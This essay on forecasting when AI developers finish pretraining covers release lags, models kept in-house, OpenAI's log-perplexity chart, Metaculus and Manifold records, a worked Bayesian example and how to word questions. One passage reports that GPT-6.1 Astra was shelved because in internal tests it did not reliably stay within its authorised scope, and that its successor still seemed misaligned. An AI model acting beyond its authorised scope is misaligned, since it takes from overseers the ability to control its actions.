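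Internal use can give an earlier bound than outside testing. Around the start of April 2026, thezvi's *AI #162* described leaks revealing that Anthropic was keeping Mythos, a model larger than its Opus models, in-house. Mythos had clearly finished pretraining by then. The February rollback of its reinforcement learning gives an even earlier bound, but Anthropic disclosed it too late to help anyone forecasting in the spring.

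### Models that never ship

If a developer keeps a model in-house permanently, there is no release date to work back from. Claude 3.5 Opus is the best-known example. In June 2024 Anthropic promised to release it "later this year", along with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku came out in October with an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Opus did not, and the promise disappeared from Anthropic's website, according to Understanding AI.

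SemiAnalysis reported in December 2024 that Anthropic used the successful model internally to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous generation's Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If customers could get most of the quality for a fifth of the price, Anthropic had little reason to sell the larger model.

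Other reporters thought the model had disappointed. Bloomberg wrote that its timetable had slipped, and both Bloomberg and The Information reported disappointment with recent large training runs at the leading companies. Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI that both explanations could be true. He reasoned that Anthropic would have sold a dramatically better Opus at a high price, as OpenAI had just done with a $200-a-month subscription. He applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's Orion, which OpenAI released two months later. A company's decision to hold back a model in a given month is therefore fairly weak evidence about the model's quality.

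The dispute matters little for the completion date, because both sides agree that Anthropic trained the model. If SemiAnalysis is right that Opus helped to improve the version of Sonnet released in October 2024, Opus's pretraining had ended before that release. An outsider could not have worked this out before December, and would have had to trust anonymous sources.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra got closer to release. In late September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved a launch planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *AI #188*, thezvi attributes the decision to alignment failures and notes that OpenAI offered the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol instead. OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and thezvi found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it still seemed "pretty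 misaligned".

OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra share a base model. If they do, the base was still released, under another name and perhaps a month or two late. If they don't, OpenAI may have completed a pretraining run that will never have a release date. The first table leaves out such runs, so its lags look shorter and more regular than they are for developers as a whole.

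### Releases without new pretraining

A release date can also mislead in the opposite direction, because the developer may have built the new product on an old base model. If SemiAnalysis is right that GPT-5 shares a base with GPT-4o, there was no new pretraining run for GPT-5, and the shared base finished pretraining before GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024. That is at least 451 days before GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025. Subtracting three months from GPT-5's release date would wrongly put the end of pretraining in early May 2025.

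Some outside analysts have tried to work out which models share a base by asking them about events from each month and plotting how often they answer correctly. A dip followed by a recovery may show where the original dataset ended and newer midtraining data began. The analysts think GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a base and GPT-5.2 has a different one. But GPT-5.2 gave about half as many correct answers as GPT-5.1, and OpenAI could have caused that even without a new base, by training the model to decline questions when it was unsure.

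In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5, which is more direct evidence. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in a test text, then averages the results. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 50% and 20%, the three values are 0.69, 0.69 and 1.61, and the log-perplexity is about 1.0.

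The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The last column below converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
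|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | Close to GPT-4's | About 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Roughly 0.82 | 44% |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | About 0.73 | 48% |

OpenAI's text gives no figure for the internal model, so 0.73 is a reading from the chart. The GPT-5.6 Sol figure is also approximate and comes from Microsoft's comparison.

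OpenAI's scores barely changed in the 33 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the much larger GPT-4.5. They then fell by nearly 0.2 within a year, an improvement more than twice as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. thezvi dates the start of the fall to GPT-5.3 and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation.

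A forecaster who assumed that every OpenAI release before 2026 came from a new pretraining run would probably have counted far too many runs. The same assumption would have been more accurate for releases in 2026.

### What equal scores can show

Two products built on the same base must have the same base score, but different bases can also have similar scores, so similar scores don't prove that two products share a base. GPT-5.2's base score is about the same as GPT-4's, yet *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* quotes OpenAI describing GPT-5.2 as improved "including in pretraining". OpenAI may have trained a smaller, cheaper model to the same standard, which would be progress that the base score doesn't measure.

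Microsoft provides an even clearer example. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, responded to OpenAI's post by publishing a score of 0.819 for a model he called MAI-2 Base, presumably the MAI-Base-2 that finished pretraining in September. Thezvi quotes him describing this as "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft and OpenAI trained the two bases separately.

Different scores are stronger evidence, since they rule out an identical base if OpenAI measured both the same way. They still don't prove that OpenAI pretrained a new base from scratch, because midtraining can also lower the score. Some outside analysts suspect that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 came from the same original run and that OpenAI repaired faulty midtraining in between. If so, the first step of the 2026 decline involved no new pretraining run.

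The chart's dates don't settle the matter either, because none of them is a completion date. Raschka labels them "release or evaluation date", so the released models are presumably plotted at their release and the internal one when OpenAI tested it. The steep fall in 2026 could include base models that OpenAI finished in late 2025, and a forecaster would still have to subtract a lag from each point.

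For the internal model, the evaluation date is the more useful kind of date, because OpenAI can only test a model that exists. Raschka wrote about the chart on 22 November 2026, so a version of the model existed by then. But developers also test checkpoints during pretraining, so the run might still have been going, and the score might have dropped further. The chart is good evidence that OpenAI had an unreleased base model better than GPT-6.2 Astra's, and weaker evidence that it had finished pretraining that model.

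### Objections to the measurements

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how a model's tokenizer splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer splits the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, because the same total error is averaged over fewer tokens. A newer model that still scores 0.91 would then be about 5% better than GPT-4, even though the chart looks flat.

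This problem can't easily explain the steep fall, which came well after the change. Suleyman suggested that companies avoid it by reporting bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = log-perplexity × number of tokens ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

The choice of test text is another difficulty. A developer that trains on more code will get a better score on OpenAI's codebase even if the model improves less at everything else. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose scores on code would be a poor measure of their general abilities because of the data they were trained on. Some of the drop in 2026 could come from a similar change in training data. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts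 that the amount of held-out text is small.

Other objections matter less for dating a run. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low score does not prove accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its score, and that nobody knows the lowest score a perfect model could reach. These are good reasons not to treat the score as a measure of intelligence, but a forecaster can still use it to tell whether the base model has changed, as long as OpenAI measures every model the same way.

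Comparing scores between companies takes more care. Microsoft's score is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had permission to use the same test text. Anthropic had published no scores by late November, and thezvi thinks securities law may prevent it from doing so until its post-listing quiet period ends on 14 December.

MAI-Base-2 is unusual in having both a published score and a narrow window for its completion date, so it could also provide the best measurement of a release lag so far. Microsoft plans to license the model's weights to "trusted partners", according to Exame. Because that would not be a public release, the lag will end only when Microsoft puts a model built on MAI-Base-2 into a product that anyone can use.

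## Turning the signals into a dated forecast

Forecasters on public platforms have been predicting the arrival of new models since at least 2023. On Metaculus, volunteers submit probabilities, which the site scores against the outcome. On Manifold, they bet play money, and the market price works as a probability. Both sites mostly ask when a company will announce or release a model, because a launch is public and can settle the question, whereas the end of pretraining may stay secret for years. Dates from these platforms therefore include the lag between the end of training and release, which a forecaster has to subtract to estimate when training finishes.

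### The long wait for GPT-5

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) opened on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. It attracted 1,229 forecasters, whose final median was 14 August 2025. This was only a week after OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August, but the forecast was easy by then because the launch was close. Earlier forecasts survive in two spin-off questions that closed around the end of 2023. In one, Metaculus (2023) asked for the announcement date depending on whether a deepfake attempt made major news that year, and in the other, depending on whether legislators introduced limits on large language models.

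| Metaculus question | Forecast as of | Median | Middle half of the probability | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake version | End of 2023 | 25 August 2024 | 18 May 2024 to 10 February 2025 | 347 days too early |
| Legislation version | Start of 2024 | 22 January 2025 | 15 June 2024 to 30 August 2025 | 197 days too early |
| Main question | August 2025 | 14 August 2025 | 30 July to 12 September 2025 | 7 days too late |

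The two early medians for the same event are five months apart. New legislation might delay a model a little, but differences in who happened to answer each version probably explain more of the gap.

Even the final forecast was partly out of date, with a quarter of its probability on dates before 30 July, which had already passed without an announcement. If forecasters had removed the days up to 7 August and kept the rest in proportion, their median would have been roughly 5 September. The final range in Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024) also began on a date that had already passed, 3 August.

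Metaculus also scores a crowd's forecasts over a question's lifetime against an even spread of probability across the possible dates. Forecasts that do only as well as the even spread score zero, and a perfect forecast would score well over 100. The crowd scored 7.0 on the main question and −3.1 on the deepfake version.

Forecasters did better over a short horizon. In May 2023 the crowd on INFER, now the RAND Forecasting Initiative, gave a 4% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 that year. *INFER forecasters* (Frick, 2023) quotes one participant who gave 1%, arguing that GPT-5 would probably take an enormous, expensive effort. The participant also listed the gaps between earlier models, including almost three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Altman had also just told Congress that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. A forecaster who gave these reasons more weight than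 the rumour of a December completion date would have forecast well.

After OpenAI's training announcement of 28 May 2024, Manifold's traders quickly cut the probability of a GPT-5 release that year from 68% to 50%, according to the creator of Manifold's question about an abandoned GPT-5 run. The odds fell from about 2.1:1 to 1:1, so the traders were treating the announcement as about twice as likely if GPT-5 was going to miss 2024 as if it was going to be released that year.

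They moved in the right direction, but perhaps not far enough. If the run began in May and took about as long as the largest recorded runs, a release in 2024 would have had to come within five months of the end of training, and GPT-4's took more than six. According to Manifold's *OpenAI* page, the market probability of a release before 2025 was down to 25% on 20 September and to 7% by 29 November.

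A forecast can fail because the model is released under a different name. In September 2024, traders in Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5* put a 62% chance on a release before March 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, and it was probably the model behind much of the talk about training. But under the market's rules, a model with another name counted only if OpenAI made clear that it was the one everyone had been expecting, so traders who had timed that run correctly still lost their bets.

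Prices for a single month were also unstable. In April 2025, traders in Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?* gave a 10% chance to August, the correct month. Prices listed in Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Oct 2025?* implied a 24% chance for August, though they may date from a few weeks later. By 12 July, prices in the Manifold question on a broad release implied 51%.

### GPT-6 arrived early

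Far fewer people tried to forecast GPT-6. The Metaculus question *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) had 16 forecasters by October 2025, with a median date of 9 March 2027. The middle half of their probability ran from 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027, a range also listed beside *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (Metaculus, 2025). OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about six months before the median and 23 days before the start of the range.

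Even well-calibrated forecasters should expect one outcome in four to come before their lower quartile, so one outcome outside the range doesn't show that these forecasters were careless. The small number of forecasters is a bigger problem. According to the listings beside H559's GPT-5 question, the median was 6 May 2027 in September 2025, with 15 forecasters, and 27 May 2027 in November, with 17. Between those two readings, it was as early as March.

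Metaculus scheduled the GPT-6 question to stay open until January 2029, and the question's exact resolution date depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations first and for ChatGPT subscribers over the following days. If OpenAI kept to that schedule, Astra came out before the forecasters' range, whether the limited access or the subscriber access counts as the release.

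Forecasting records on broader AI questions suggest that crowds have some skill, but these records don't test predictions of training dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) cites an analysis in which Metaculus' forecasts on AI had a Brier score of 0.160. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so zero is perfect. A simple forecast based on how often past questions had resolved "yes" scored 0.248. Metaculus' advantage over this simple forecast was smaller for AI than for the average topic. Epoch AI later reviewed 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the companies reached $30.4 billion.

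### A forecast from scratch

In this invented example, a developer has a nearly finished data centre and has said that it will train a new base model there. Month 0 is the start of January 2027, so month 6 is the start of July.

The forecaster thinks training will start at month 0, 2 or 4, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and will last 2, 4 or 8 months, with the same probabilities. Each length is twice the one before because errors in the duration formula multiply. Four months is slightly longer than the largest recorded runs took, and eight is close to the economic limit.

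| | Lasts 2 months | Lasts 4 months | Lasts 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at month 0 | Ends month 2 (6.25%) | Ends month 4 (12.5%) | Ends month 8 (6.25%) |
| Starts at month 2 | Ends month 4 (12.5%) | Ends month 6 (25%) | Ends month 10 (12.5%) |
| Starts at month 4 | Ends month 6 (6.25%) | Ends month 8 (12.5%) | Ends month 12 (6.25%) |

Each percentage is the probability of the start multiplied by the probability of the length. Adding the cells with the same end month gives 6.25% for month 2, 25% for month 4, 31.25% for month 6, 18.75% for month 8, 12.5% for month 10 and 6.25% for month 12. Month 6 is the median and the most likely month, but there is a 68.75% chance that training ends in another month.

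Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the start and length of the run are independent, and they may not be. A shortage of chips could both delay a run and slow it down. In the extreme case, the earliest start always goes with the shortest run and the latest start with the longest, so training ends at month 2 (25%), month 6 (50%) or month 12 (25%). A fixed deadline would have the opposite effect, because the developer would shorten a run that started late. If later starts always went with shorter runs, training would end at month 6 (75%) or month 8 (25%).

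The forecaster's probabilities for when the run starts and how long it lasts don't change across these cases, but the latest possible finish date is month 12 in one and month 8 in another. It is worth asking what would make this developer start late, and whether the same cause would change the length of the run, before working on more precise inputs.

### Updating on a chief executive's promise

At month 5, the chief executive says that training is under way and will end by month 6. How far this should move the forecast depends on how likely the executive would be to say it for each possible end date. Suppose the probability is 0.6 if training will end at month 6, 0.3 if it will end at month 8 and 0.1 if it will end later. The probability is zero for months 2 and 4, because training would already be over. These probabilities don't have to add up to one, because each is for a different end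 date.

Months 10 and 12 together had a probability of 18.75%, so the new probability of month 6 is

(0.3125 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3125 × 0.6 + 0.1875 × 0.3 + 0.1875 × 0.1) = 71%

Month 8 gets 21%, month 10 gets 5% and month 12 gets 2%. These percentages depend largely on the choice of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which is a judgement. It allows for a slip of about two months, roughly the most that any of Musk's short-range dates could have slipped.

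Now suppose the executive would say "by month 6" whatever the true date was, perhaps because investors were listening. The 0.6 then applies to every remaining month and cancels out:

0.3125 ÷ (0.3125 + 0.1875 + 0.1875) = 45%

The forecaster has still learned that training was going on at month 5, which rules out a finish in month 2 or 4. Any other proof that the run was still going then would also rule those months out, so the date itself adds nothing.

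In the first version, the probability of month 6 rises from 31% to 71%, and about a third of that rise comes from the words "under way". A forecaster who thinks the two kinds of speaker are equally likely should put the probability at 56%. This is a little below the midpoint of 45% and 71% because a speaker who always makes the same promise is more likely than the other kind to have made this one.

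Silence usually justifies a smaller update. Suppose month 7 arrives with no news, and the developer announces the end of a run within a month only 30% of the time. The probability that training ended at month 6 then falls only from 71% to 64%. Month 6 should stay in the forecast because the developer would probably have stayed silent even if training had finished then.

### Allowing for failure and a later launch

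The forecast so far assumes that the developer finishes the run. Suppose that, after the executive's statement, there is still a 10% chance (a placeholder figure) that the developer abandons it. The probability of each completion date then drops by a tenth. This is a simplification, because a longer run has more time to fail, so the probabilities for later months should probably drop by more.

Forecasting a release date also requires an estimate of the lag between the end of training and release. The last column below assumes this lag is two months with 50% probability, four months with 25% and six months with 25%, which is roughly in line with the known lags.

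| Month | Completion, before the statement | Completion, after the statement | With a 10% chance of abandonment | First release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 31% | 71% | 64% | 0% |
| 8 | 19% | 21% | 19% | 32% |
| 10 | 13% | 5% | 4% | 26% |
| 12 | 6% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| 14 to 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The chance of abandonment barely changes the central estimate, but it has a large effect on high-confidence forecasts. A forecaster who left it out could be 93% confident that pretraining would be over by month 8, the start of September 2027. Accounting for it lowers that to 84%, and confidence doesn't reach 90% until month 12. If the chance of abandonment were any higher, confidence would never reach 90%.

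The lag between completion and release makes the release date harder to predict than the completion date. The most likely completion month has a probability of 64%, while the most likely release month has half that. The median release is month 10, and there is about a one in five chance that the model isn't out by month 12. The developer could also finish the model and not release it, as Anthropic reportedly did with Claude 3.5 Opus. Allowing a 10% chance of that would reduce the probability of each release date by a tenth.

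A forecaster should publish both distributions, or at least state which one a headline date comes from. In this example, "probably July" and "probably by November" both follow from the same beliefs.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some of the others weren't due yet. Questions about training dates are harder to resolve, and question writers have to address several problems in the wording beforehand.

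1. The question should name one event. In Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?*, the creator had to explain on 11 July, less than three weeks before the deadline, that an announcement without public access wouldn't count. "Finishes training" is even more ambiguous, so the question should name the phase.

2. It should survive a change of name. GPT-6 Astra doesn't clearly settle Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a product named ChatGPT6?* (2025). The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* was better. It accepted any name as long as the model was GPT-4's successor and not an update such as GPT-4.5.

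3. It should define access. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st* counted commercial access for "at least some users". Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?*, a copy of a question on the betting site Polymarket, excluded closed betas and private access. A launch limited to selected companies could count under one rule and not under the other.

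4. It should list the acceptable evidence and set a separate deadline for it. A run that ends in June may become public only in November.

5. It should cover evidence that gives a range. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 finished pretraining between 7 and 30 September 2026, so nobody outside the company can settle whether it finished by 15 September.

6. It should specify what happens if no evidence appears.

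The last problem has no clean solution. If silence resolves the question as "no", the forecast depends partly on how open the developer is. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a run ends on time and a 30% chance that, if it does, acceptable evidence comes out. The forecast should then be 24%, which looks like pessimism about the run. Manifold's question about an abandoned GPT-5 run had this weakness. One trader bet against it because "we're unlikely to find out", and the market's probability had dropped to 7% by November 2025, which is weak evidence about whether OpenAI abandoned a run.

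Alternatively, the forecaster can cancel the question when no evidence appears. Each probability then still means the chance that training finishes by the given date. But developers are more likely to talk about runs that went well, so the remaining questions will make anyone who expects training to finish on time look more accurate than they are. Cancelling still seems better for completion dates, provided the forecaster also reports how many questions were cancelled.

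A usable question might be worded like this:

> Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for a base model from November 2026 to January 2027. Will it finish pretraining that model on or before 30 June 2027? Pretraining excludes midtraining and post-training. The evidence must be published by 31 December 2027, and must be either a dated statement by Anthropic or one of its executives or a document that two named news organisations have verified. The question is cancelled if there is no such evidence by then, or if the evidence gives only a range of dates that includes both 30 June and 1 July.

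### Counting the same rumour twice

Forecasters who collect many signals can easily count the same one several times. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, suggested in an interview that the company would have AI with PhD-level ability at specific tasks in about a year and a half. She was describing a level of ability, but others took her timeline as a date for GPT-5. Pike, in *Pushing the Frontier*, used the interview to support a forecast of the end of 2025. A Reddit user called dogesator considered it stronger evidence than an extrapolation from the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The background text of Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* cites Digital Trends for a "projected release in late 2025 or early 2026". Commenters on *Zachary's Shortform* discussed why OpenAI had "pushed back GPT-5 to late 2025", a claim that probably came from the same interview.

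Most of the agreement came from one remark, though a reader who found all of these might have thought that several people had arrived at the same date independently. Pike had another source, the investor Nat Friedman, who had said that big new pretraining efforts take about three years. But Friedman may have got that figure from the same gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 that dogesator had extrapolated. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the shared date was only about four months too late, but it would still have been a mistake to become more confident with each repetition.

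In the worked forecast, the executive's statement raised the probability of month 6 to 71%. If three outlets report that one statement and the forecaster treats each report as new evidence, the forecaster will apply the factors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 three times. The probability will rise to 86% after the second report and 93% after the third. The forecaster will then put the chance that month 6 is wrong at 7%, when it should be 29%.

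The correct calculation, for each possible completion date, is

probability of both reports = probability of the first × probability of the second, given the first

If the second outlet copies the first, the last term is the same for every date, so it cancels out and the forecast doesn't move. One test is whether the second outlet would have repeated a different date if the first had printed one. If so, its report adds nothing. An outlet with its own source adds something, but less than it seems to if both sources were reading the same internal schedule, because an overly optimistic schedule would make both reports wrong in the same direction.

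Market prices cause the same problem. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?* (2024) was based on a single report, in which an anonymous source said that OpenAI was still training GPT-5. A forecaster who read the report and then treated the price as independent evidence would have counted that source twice. Likewise, the fall from 68% to 50% in May 2024 reflected traders' reaction to OpenAI's post, so a forecaster who had already updated on the post should have changed their forecast little, if at all, when the price moved.

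Agreement between platforms can be misleading too. Nikos Bosse compared 64 questions on both Metaculus and Manifold and found Metaculus more accurate on 48. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as writing that an ambitious Manifold user should write a bot to trade on Metaculus' forecasts. If enough traders did this, the two sites would nearly always agree, and checking the second would add almost no information.
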